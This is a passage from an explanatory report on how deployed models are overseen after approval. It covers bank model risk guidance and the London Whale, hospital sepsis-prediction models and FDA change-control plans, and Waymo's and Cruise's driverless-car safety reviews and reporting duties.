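Suppose a bank with $80 billion in assets builds a model for personal loans. The model uses an applicant's income, debts and repayment history to estimate their chance of defaulting within a year.

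The bank first enters the model in its *inventory*, a list of every model in development or use. The entry might name the model's owner, version, purpose and data sources. The inventory helps the bank find risks that several models share. If three models take income data from the same supplier and the supplier changes its format, all three may produce errors on the same day.

Next, the bank rates the model's importance, which SR 26-2 calls *materiality*. This depends on how much business relies on the model and what the bank uses it for. The bank will use the loan model to decide on about 40,000 loans a year, worth $600 million, so the model gets a high rating and a thorough validation. A model that forecasts queues in branches would get a low rating. The bank might just list that model and watch for changes that would make it important.

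Analysts who did not build the loan model then validate it. They examine its design and assumptions, test its predictions and check the plan for monitoring it. The developers trained it on loans from 2020 to 2022, so the analysts test it on loans from 2023. They also notice that the training data include only people who received loans. Nobody knows whether the rejected applicants would have repaid, so the model is least reliable for the kinds of people the bank used to turn away.

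The analysts therefore approve the model with limits. The bank may use it only for loans of up to $25,000 to applicants with at least two years of credit history. The loan software enforces both limits. If the marketing department later wants to use the scores to decide who gets a credit card offer, the analysts must review that use separately. SR 26-2 also accepts that a bank may urgently need a model before validation is complete, and suggests limiting its use or monitoring it more closely in the meantime.

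The bank makes 10,000 loans with the model in the first quarter of 2025. A year after the last of them, it compares predicted with actual defaults:

| Band (predicted default rate) | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk (1%) | 5,000 | 50 | 54 | 1.1% |
| Medium risk (3%) | 3,000 | 90 | 116 | 3.9% |
| High risk (8%) | 2,000 | 160 | 230 | 11.5% |
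| All loans | 10,000 | 300 | 400 | 4.0% |

There were 100 more defaults than the model predicted, an excess of a third. If defaults were independent, chance could hardly explain that gap, because the total would have a standard deviation of about 17. But defaults can be linked, as when a large local employer closes and many borrowers miss payments at once. The analysts therefore need to find out whether the model was wrong from the start or the economy changed after approval.

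The model still puts the three bands in the right order, so the bank can *recalibrate* it by adjusting the predicted rates to match experience. It works better to adjust each band separately than to raise every prediction by a third, which would predict 67 defaults in the low band, where there were 54, and 213 in the high band, where there were 230. If the bank makes money on high-risk loans only when fewer than 10% default, loans that looked profitable at the predicted 8% lose money at the actual 11.5%. The bank then has to charge more for them or stop making them.

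If the high band had defaulted less often than the medium band, the model would be ranking people wrongly, and recalibration would not be enough. The bank would have to withdraw the model, return to its previous one and build a new one. SR 26-2 also mentions *overlays*, which are adjustments that people make to a model's output. An overlay is quick to apply, but a bank can use it as an excuse to put off repairing the model.

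By the time the bank can make this comparison, at the end of March 2026, it has made another 40,000 loans with the same model. If those borrowers default at the same rate as the earlier ones, the bank will have about 400 more defaults on these loans than it planned for. It therefore also needs earlier signs of trouble, such as the share of borrowers who miss their first payment, or a stability index that shows whether the mix of applicants has changed.

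### Effective challenge

Validation is of little use if the bank can ignore the results. SR 11-7 made *effective challenge* its guiding principle, and SR 26-2 keeps it. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies define effective challenge as critical analysis by objective experts who assess a model's risks and bring about changes, from development through monitoring. These experts need enough independence to stay objective and enough standing in the organisation to force a change.

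Suppose one of the analysts thinks an 8% default estimate is too low for the high band, because government support during the pandemic kept defaults unusually low in 2020 and 2021, but the head of lending wants to launch before Christmas. An analyst with enough standing can refuse approval until the developers correct the estimate, or can cap lending to that band. An analyst without that standing can only write a memo, which the head of lending can ignore. Axon's ethics board was in a similar position when it voted 8–4 against the company's drone pilot.

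Separating model reviewers from developers is not enough to ensure a sound review. If the analyst reviewing a credit model doesn't understand such models, the developers can explain away any objection. If the analyst's bonus depends on the number of loans, even an expert has a reason to approve the model. SR 26-2 recognises that developers and validators may have conflicting incentives, but says the quality of validation depends on its rigour, not on how the bank organises its risk department. This helps banks that cannot afford a separate validation team, but it could also allow a large bank to move its validators closer to the developers whose work they check.

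In many banks, internal auditors also check whether staff are validating models properly, without repeating the validation themselves. But validators and auditors are still employees, and a determined chief executive may be able to put pressure on both. Neely's question for executives, about when a review last changed a deployment decision, is also a useful test of validators.

### The London Whale

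JPMorgan Chase had independent model reviewers and many risk limits in 2012, but still lost about $6.2 billion on one portfolio. Its traders in London had built up large positions in credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether companies default. The positions were so large that one of the traders became known as the London Whale.

The bank measured the portfolio's risk partly by *value at risk*, or VaR, an estimate of the daily loss that the portfolio should exceed on only one trading day in 20. In January 2012 the unit that held the portfolio went over its VaR limit. At the end of the month, the bank's reviewers approved a new VaR model, which roughly halved the reported risk and brought the unit back under its limit. By the end of March the portfolio had about tripled in size.

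JPMorgan's own task force reported in January 2013 that the new model ran on spreadsheets and that staff copied data from one to another by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably made the portfolio look less volatile than it was. The reviewers knew about the manual process and approved the model on the understanding that the unit would automate it, but it never did. The task force also found some evidence that reviewers had hurried because of the limit breach, and that this may have made them more willing to overlook the problems.

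The reviewers had the necessary knowledge and formal independence. They seem to have lacked either the standing to resist a business that urgently wanted a lower number or the will to use that standing. A condition of approval also had no effect because no control enforced it. If the bank had blocked use of the model until the unit finished automating it, the unit would have had to reduce its positions or openly ask for a higher limit.

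A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2013 that monitoring had flagged more than 330 breaches of the unit's risk limits in the first four months of 2012. Managers often approved the breaches or raised the limits, so the warnings did not make the traders sell. In May 2012 the bank returned to its old VaR model and restated the unit's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

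The JPMorgan case suggests that a bank can have reviewers, limits and monitoring and still fail because nobody will stop a profitable business. It is weak evidence against the principles in SR 11-7, because they were only nine months old at the time and JPMorgan did not follow them.

Evidence that the regime works is harder to find. The large banks have all had similar guidance since 2011, so there is no obvious comparison group without it. When a validator stops a bad model, the loss never happens and the public seldom hears about it. Banks have kept using these methods for years, which suggests that they find them useful, but they also had to satisfy examiners.

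### What SR 26-2 leaves out

The agencies expect SR 26-2 to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also matter to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models. This focus on larger banks seems reasonable when a small bank has only a few simple models, but a customer wrongly rejected by a faulty model is harmed just as much at a small bank as at a large one.

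SR 26-2 is not binding, and the agencies say they will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor model risk management leads to a violation of law or an "unsafe or unsound" practice. In August 2026 the OCC (2026) and the FDIC issued a final rule on such practices and on *matters requiring attention*, the formal notices in which examiners tell a bank to fix a problem. The OCC said it wanted to focus on the most significant risks. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators in October to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, warning that these policies could obstruct oversight of AI risks.

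The third gap, which matters most for newer systems, is the guidance's limited scope. SR 26-2 covers traditional statistical models and other kinds of AI, but it excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, which would probably have excluded Knight Capital's order router. The agencies expect each bank to work out suitable controls for everything outside the guidance's scope. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes this approach for leaving bankers to resolve many concerns about agents themselves.

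One argument for leaving agents out is that applying the old checks to them might create a lot of paperwork without making them much safer. The loan model produces one number, which the bank can compare a year later with whether the borrower defaulted. An agent may take hundreds of different actions, many with no single right answer, and its vendor may change it every few weeks.

But a single loan application can involve systems on both sides of the boundary. Suppose the bank uses an AI agent to read applicants' payslips and enter their income into the loan model. SR 26-2 covers the model but not the agent. If the agent reads a monthly salary of $4,000 as a fortnightly one, it enters more than double the applicant's real income, and the model underestimates the risk. A year later the analysts might see more defaults than the model predicted and recalibrate it, even though the error came from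 the agent.

The UK defines the scope of its guidance differently. The Prudential Regulation Authority's model risk principles, SS1/23, took effect in May 2024 for banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. The principles have no general exclusion for generative AI, and they expect each bank to make a named senior manager responsible for model risk. Singapore's central bank went further in November 2025, when it proposed AI risk guidelines that explicitly cover agents. There is not enough public evidence to show that either approach prevents more harm than the American one.

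### What examiners ask about AI agents

In April 2026 the three US agencies promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. Such a request collects views and does not impose rules. By early December there was no sign that they had issued it.

*US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a June Reuters report published in The Standard and based on unnamed sources, describes US bank examiners' questions about AI in lending, identity checks and sanctions screening. Examiners ask whether a tool can reach data it should not have, whether the bank has a "kill switch", and who has the authority to intervene. They also ask about vendors' subcontractors and, in some cases, how the bank would leave a vendor after a security breach. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears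 Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported further questions about Chinese-developed technology, agents in cyber defence and banks' ability to control increasingly autonomous systems.

State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the agencies' umbrella group has published questions, document lists and risk tiers that state examiners may use.

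The OCC set out its own approach on 4 November in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title follows a recent executive order and refers to AI in general, not to machines far cleverer than people. The framework is mainly for generative AI and agents, which SR 26-2 leaves out.

Under this framework, examiners may judge an agent's risk by what happens if it fails, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it. The technology matters less. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts (OCC, 2026). This approach sensibly corrects the habit of giving the newest technology the most attention.

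*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists what examiners may look for. Before launch and after any material change, a bank might record what an AI agent is for, which data and systems it can use, what actions it can take, and when a person must review or suspend it. The bank would monitor both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm. For riskier agents, it might also rehearse containment, suspension and recovery.

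The bank could allow the payslip agent to read documents and enter incomes but not to approve loans. Staff could check 100 entries a week against the original payslips, and the bank could suspend the agent if more than two were wrong. Staff would find a common reading error within days, long before it appeared in the default figures.

Much of this framework resembles the earlier guidance on models, with permissions and suspension added. But it is written for examiners, and Morrison Foerster notes that it sets no expectations or enforceable requirements for banks. An examiner would probably raise concerns if a bank could not say who may stop its agent, but whether the examiner could require a fix would depend on other rules.

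Some banks would struggle with that question. Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software and services, asked 230 US banking professionals in which area of AI risk their bank was least prepared. Of these, 34% named kill switches and 38% named reporting AI failures to regulators. The figures do not show that 72% of banks lack either one, although American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* adds them together in its headline. Respondents picked their bank's weakest area, so a bank with a poor kill switch and even worse reporting would count only under reporting.

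Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former Bank of America technology executive, told American Banker that a kill switch counts as a control only after the bank has tested it in production. He also wants banks to decide in advance who will inform customers and the regulator after a shutdown.

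## How is medical AI overseen after clearance?

Banks test a credit model on their own loans before they rely on it, but hospitals have often adopted AI models without first testing them on their own patients. The best-known example is a model that predicts sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want a warning before a patient is obviously ill. Epic Systems, a medical records software company, released the model in 2018 to score each patient's risk, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

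### The Epic sepsis model

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model's AUROC was 0.63, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect discrimination. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its fact sheet, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

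At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the Epic Sepsis Model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, yet it flagged 18% of all patients (Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). Only about one in eight of the flagged patients had sepsis. In just 7% of sepsis cases, the model caught a patient whom clinicians had missed.

These results do not prove that the model had worked better elsewhere. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic "isn't wrong" in its own analysis but had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers thought too imprecise. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors usually order antibiotics once they suspect an infection, so a model can look accurate by flagging patients they have already started treating.

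In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran the original model in the background at four American health systems, using the same clinical definition of sepsis at each. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 at the worst site to 0.84 at the best, so a hospital could have bought a model that performed well elsewhere and got poor results from the same code. Earlier tests of the model found an even wider range, from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. One likely reason is that some hospitals treat more complicated patients, whose sepsis is harder to predict.

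In 2022 Epic released version 2, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. All four systems did so, and version 2 beat the original at every one, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92. But the number of patients flagged still differed widely. Michigan and MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, each had about 270 visits a day during the study. If each had set its threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, version 2 would have flagged about 50 patients a day at Michigan, of whom about seven had sepsis, and about 14 at MetroHealth, of whom about three had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 35 at MetroHealth, so Michigan would have missed many more cases with MetroHealth's setting.

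Epic told the researchers that by August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 were still using the original. The original may work fairly well at some of these, but they would need to test it on their own patients to know.

### Approving changes in advance

Local testing matters most for software that no regulator has reviewed. US law excludes some medical software from the FDA's authority, and Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* describes how the agency has relaxed its oversight of tools whose recommendations clinicians can check for themselves. Software that counts as a medical device usually needs the FDA's permission before it can be sold. Most AI devices get that permission through *clearance*, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared,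 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* points out that clearance does not require a prospective study of whether the device works in practice.

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A manufacturer that needs to change the device later generally has to make another submission. A company that wanted to retrain its model every few months might have to keep reapplying or leave a known weakness in place.

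A *predetermined change control plan* lets the FDA approve certain changes before the manufacturer makes them. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what the plan should contain, and the FDA issued the current version in August 2025. The manufacturer first lists the specific changes it intends to make and the performance it expects from each. It then writes a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing the new version and delivering the update. The protocol includes the results the new version must achieve. Finally, the manufacturer assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how its tests will control the risks.

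The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it authorises both, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without seeking authorisation again, provided it follows the protocol.

In one of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer plans to retrain the model behind an alarm that warns intensive-care staff when a patient becomes unstable. The goal is to reduce false alarms without missing many more emergencies. The FDA gives no figures, so suppose the original alarm catches 90% of emergencies and the plan allows that rate to fall by at most three percentage points. In testing, the new version raises 30% fewer false alarms and catches 895 of 1,000 emergencies, or 89.5%. The margin of error is about two points, so the true rate is very likely above the 87% minimum. The manufacturer can release the update, revise the labelling and tell users.

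If the manufacturer had tested only 200 emergencies and the new version had caught 179, the rate would also have been 89.5%, but with a margin of error of about four points. The true rate could then have been below 87%, so the update would have failed. In this example, the FDA compares each new version with the original device, which stops small losses from adding up to a large one over several updates.

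If the retrained alarm could also predict emergencies before they begin, the manufacturer would need a new submission before marketing it for that purpose, because the plan did not cover that use. It would probably also need one if it made a planned change but departed from the protocol, for instance by judging the new version against a different reference standard. If it went ahead without a new submission, the FDA could seek an injunction or seize the devices. The August 2025 version of the guidance includes a flowchart to help manufacturers decide whether a change needs a new submission, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

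A plan like this would have helped the invented hospital with one of its problems, because the vendor would have had to test version 2.0 of the triage model against agreed criteria before the overnight update. The guidance also includes questions for manufacturers about whether users can decline an update and whether there are criteria for rolling it back. But like the EU's rule on substantial modifications, the plan would not have covered the arrival of the nursing home's residents.

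Most manufacturers of AI devices do not use change control plans, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Some may have no changes planned, and others may find it hard to specify later changes before they have sold the first version. The FDA's priorities for 2026 included final guidance on change control plans for medical devices in general. Its broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life was on a secondary list, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA device guidance agenda*.

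### Injury reports and recalls

Once a device is on sale, the manufacturer must report to the FDA any deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 such reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023. More than 98% concerned fewer than five devices, and most involved either a machine that identifies microbes or a blood glucose app. These products were not necessarily the most dangerous, because their makers may have been more diligent about reporting and the database does not record how often people use each device.

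None of the reports gave the location of the event, and 73% did not indicate whether the person reporting it was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices in general. The database classified two events as deaths, but neither written description indicated that the device was responsible.

The system works better for a pump that breaks than for a model that slowly gets worse. When the triage model's detection rate fell from 94% to 86%, it missed eight more of every 100 patients who later needed intensive care. Each missed patient might have looked like an ordinary difficult case, and a nurse would have had no single malfunction to report. Babic and colleagues point out that drift does not fit the FDA's usual idea of a malfunction.

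In a recall, a manufacturer corrects a device or removes it from use, so a software fix can count as one. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 of 950 AI devices (6.3%) had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of these. Forty-three percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all devices cleared in the same way. More than half were still unresolved when the study ended, including 20 that had been open for more than three years.

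Manufacturers seem to recall AI devices more often when no clinical study has been reported. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, looked at 903 AI devices, of which manufacturers had recalled 43, typically about 15 months after authorisation. They had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. This difference may be weaker evidence for better review before sale than it appears, because companies that run studies may be more careful in other ways too. Manufacturers had also recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of those that were software alone, so some recalls may have had little to do with AI. When Ren and colleagues adjusted for such differences, the link between clinical studies and recalls became much less certain.

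AI devices do not seem unusually dangerous by these measures. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that manufacturers had recalled 5.8% of them, a lower rate than earlier studies found for comparable devices without AI. But a low recall rate is reassuring only if people notice the faults that should lead to recalls.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA could require tests on new patients before sale, or issue clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. An expiry date would prompt a re-review without anyone having to remember it. But patients might lose a useful device because its manufacturer filed late, so the FDA would need a way to grant extensions.

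The FDA has mostly been asking questions. In a September 2025 request for comment, it acknowledged that companies evaluate many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change. It asked how hospitals and manufacturers monitor devices, what prompts them to look more closely, and what they do when performance declines. The FDA described the request, which closed on 1 December 2025, as a basis for discussion and not a proposed change in policy, so manufacturers and hospitals are still mainly responsible for noticing a decline.

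### How many hospitals check

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* analyses the latest national figures, which come from a 2024 survey by the American Hospital Association. In that survey, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their medical records system. The table shows how many of those hospitals evaluated their models.

| Type of evaluation | At least some models | All or most models |
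|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% |

Testing had become more thorough since 2023, when 63% of hospitals tested all or most of their models for accuracy and 44% did so for bias. The 2023 survey did not cover monitoring.

Hardly any hospitals said they did no monitoring, but 18% did not know whether they did any. The survey went to whoever knew most about the hospital's information technology, typically the chief information officer. If that person does not know whether anyone is monitoring the models, probably no one is clearly responsible for acting on the results. About three-quarters of hospitals said several people or groups were accountable for evaluating AI, so each may leave the work to the others.

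The survey probably makes hospitals' monitoring look better than it is. Only about half of the invited hospitals responded, and the questions did not measure the quality of monitoring. A hospital that glanced at a chart once a year could have given the same answer as one that calculated a detection rate every month.

A study of the 2023 survey found that hospitals with high operating margins and those in larger systems were more likely to test models on their own patients, Healthcare Dive reported. So were hospitals that built their own models, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. This is probably because building and testing a model take similar skills. The hospitals that depend most on a vendor's figures therefore often seem to have the least money and expertise to check them.

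### Replacing a model or switching it off

The four health systems that adopted version 2 of the sepsis model show how a hospital can combine review with monitoring. Each first tuned the new version on data from its own past patients. When version 2 went live, staff began to receive its alerts, while the original kept calculating scores without showing them to staff. This let the researchers compare the two versions on the same patients. They also checked performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no large differences beyond those explained by the groups' underlying sepsis rates.

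Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently before choosing one, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. Replacing a model that staff already use often poses this problem, which makes the new model harder to evaluate. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the researchers' definition of sepsis. The alerts could therefore make the model look more accurate than it was. Sepsis rates did not rise noticeably after the switch, which suggests that the effect was small.

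Michigan had earlier switched its alerts off. In April 2020 the pandemic changed the hospital's mix of patients, and the original model began to raise too many false alarms, as Finlayson and colleagues reported in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2021. Nobody had updated the model. The hospital could stop the alerts because staff who noticed the problem could reach someone with the authority to act, unlike staff at the invented hospital. Michigan later resumed using the original model, then moved to version 2 in November 2024.

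UW Health's standing sub-committees are more permanent, but their published results describe the process, and neither they nor Wong and colleagues measured deaths. These hospitals have shown that they can compare, replace and withdraw models, but it is uncertain how many patients benefit.

### Hospitals that cannot afford their own analysts

Small hospitals can reasonably object that they have no data scientists and little money to hire any. They are also less likely to use predictive AI. In the 2024 survey, 37% of independent hospitals used it, compared with 86% of hospitals in a larger system.

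Even with more money, a small hospital would have too few patients to measure its model's performance precisely. Suppose a rural hospital treats 20 patients with sepsis a year and its model catches 12 of them, or 60%. The margin of error is about 21 percentage points, so the true rate could be from about 39% to 81%, and the hospital would learn little from a year of data. If ten similar hospitals combined their results, the margin would shrink to about seven points.

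In 2024, Shah, Halamka and colleagues proposed in the medical journal JAMA that the United States set up a national network of laboratories to test health AI. A small hospital could then read an independent report instead of relying on the vendor's fact sheet. But a laboratory that tested the original sepsis model on one set of patients might have reported an AUROC of 0.84 and misled a hospital where the true figure was 0.65.

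A shared service could instead run the test on each hospital's own data. Wong and colleagues did this separately at each of the four health systems, using the same definitions and combining only the results, so no patient records moved between sites. A regional group could employ one analyst to write the code and run it for all its members. If the analyst cost $150,000 a year and served 15 hospitals, each would pay $10,000 a year.

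Each hospital would still need to watch for simple faults, such as missing blood counts, and have someone who could switch the model off. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available, so version 2 had no reliable score for them. A small hospital doesn't need a data scientist to check how quickly its laboratory returns blood counts. If the results usually come too late for the model to help, the hospital may do better to spend the money on faster tests.

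## How are driverless cars supervised after they are allowed on the road?

Developers of driverless cars drove too few test miles to measure their cars' death rate precisely, just as a small hospital sees too few patients to measure its model's performance precisely. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. A test fleet could therefore drive for years without killing anyone and still be more dangerous than human drivers.

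### How many miles a test would need

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet of driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no deadlier than human drivers. The figure again follows from the rule of three. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

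Few fleets will have a perfect record, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles needed when some crashes occur:

| What the test has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

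Google's fleet, which later became Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by 2015. That was nearly enough to draw some conclusions about its crash rate, but far too few miles to draw any about its death rate. The standard for comparison also changes, because the death rate from human driving fell by more than a third between 1994 and 2013. Kalra and Paddock recommended simulations, pilot schemes and rules that change as evidence comes in, and wrote that regulation "cannot take a one-shot approach".

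Ten years later, Waymo has driven nearly enough miles. Waymo (2026) reports more than 220 million miles without a human driver through March 2026. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have caused about 2.4 deaths over that distance. A fleet as dangerous as those drivers would have had a 9% chance of causing none, so even a record of no deaths would have fallen just short of RAND's standard. Waymo also drove these miles after regulators had allowed its cars on the road, so the results could not inform that decision.

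### Waymo's approvals and daily controls

Waymo reviews each major change before release and then limits how it uses the new version. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the process from inside the company. Each of 12 criteria has a named person responsible for it. The criteria include cybersecurity, obeying traffic rules, the predicted crash rate and how often cars stop where they shouldn't. One test compares the software's reactions with those of a simulated driver who is sober and watching the road. A committee of senior managers considers a report on each criterion and makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides.

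The board also sets the conditions of release. It chooses the *operational design domain*, which is the set of roads, weather and other conditions in which the cars may drive. For example, it can approve a release but exclude dense fog. It also caps the fleet's total mileage, divides the miles between cities and sets the pace of the rollout. Separate reviews check that the company's operations, which include remote and roadside assistance for the cars, can support the new release.

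After launch, a Field Safety programme monitors the service for new risks and can suspend all or part of it. Favarò and colleagues report that single events have blocked a release and restricted a service already running. According to *Safe to Deploy* (2025), Waymo repeats the review before it makes safety-relevant software updates, enters new areas or introduces new vehicles. State agencies also review expansions. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved a wider domain for Waymo in November 2025, and the company then asked a second agency to approve an updated passenger safety plan (Waymo, *Advice Letter 0004*, 2026).

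The early stages of a rollout can be too small to reveal a fault. Suppose a fleet drives four million miles a week, and a bad update causes one serious crash per million miles. If 5% of the cars had the update, there would be about an 80% chance of no serious crash in the first week, and the company could conclude that the update was safe. It needs to track events that happen more often than crashes.

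Outsiders cannot judge how strict the review is, because Waymo has not published the numerical targets. Favarò and colleagues say that industry and regulators first need to agree on which measures to use.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's results are easier to check than its targets. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) summarises a peer-reviewed Waymo study of 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

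The company's newer analysis of 220 million miles found a 94% reduction in crashes with serious or fatal injuries, regardless of who was at fault. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars also had 92% fewer insurance claims for injuries than the overall driving population, and 90% fewer than recent cars with modern driver assistance, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

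This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have been safer than human drivers where they operate. It may not apply elsewhere, since the cars use only city roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The figures also average over many software versions, so if last week's update made the cars worse, the change would be too small to notice among 220 million older miles.

### Cruise in 2023

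In August 2023 a California agency authorised Waymo and General Motors' subsidiary Cruise to run driverless taxi services in San Francisco (KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco*). Within three months, Cruise had lost the deployment permit it also held from the DMV.

The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) describes a crash on the evening of 2 October. Another vehicle hit a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard, ran over the pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, and travelled about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

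The next day, Cruise representatives met DMV officials and showed them video that ended at the first stop. According to the DMV, they did not disclose that the car had moved again. The DMV found out from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver. Within days, Cruise grounded its driverless fleet nationwide, as Hull and Welch (2023) reported in *GM’s Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*.

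In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how their software responded after a crash. It estimated that, without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. To rule out a fault that rare, testers would have needed to drive between 30 million and 300 million miles without such a crash. A reviewer could also have seen the rule that made the cars pull over after a crash and approved it, because pulling over is usually the right thing to do.

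The DMV had the authority to stop the cars, but it did not receive the full video until 11 days after the crash, then took another 11 days to suspend the permits. Cruise's first reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, also left out the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate later found that staff had meant to show regulators the whole video, but that poor internet connections interfered and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud.

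In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete reports. It also admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. It paid another $112,500 in a settlement with California's Public Utilities Commission. These were small sums for a subsidiary of General Motors, which stopped funding the taxi service that December. Regulators could punish Cruise for the omission because it had a duty to report, although that duty did not make the company candid at first.

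### What American companies must report

NHTSA has required crash reports since 2021 under a standing general order, and it relaxed the requirements in June 2025. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains the current version. A company must report a crash if its automated system was in use at the time or within the previous 30 seconds. For driverless cars, there are two deadlines:

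- The company has five days from learning of a crash if someone died or went to hospital, the car struck a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, an airbag inflated, or a vehicle needed towing.
- It has until the 15th of the following month to report a less serious crash with property damage, if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, the car struck something, or no other vehicle was involved.

Companies previously had one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA argues that this deadline forced them to keep staff available at weekends, even though its own follow-up often began several days later. It also says that most companies contact it directly after a notable crash. That is a fair reason to relax the deadline for those companies, but a regulator most needs a firm deadline for the others. NHTSA also stopped asking for a monthly report from companies with no crashes, so it may be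 harder to tell whether a company that files nothing had no crashes or failed to report them.

Crash reports are hard to turn into crash rates because companies do not have to include mileage. A company that reports 20 crashes has one-fifth the crash rate of a company that reports 10 if it drove ten times as far. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* therefore compares only the mix of crash types. According to NHTSA, companies also sometimes confused driverless systems with driver assistance in their reports.

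Dangerous driving that does not end in a crash falls outside the order altogether.

### Waymo and the school buses

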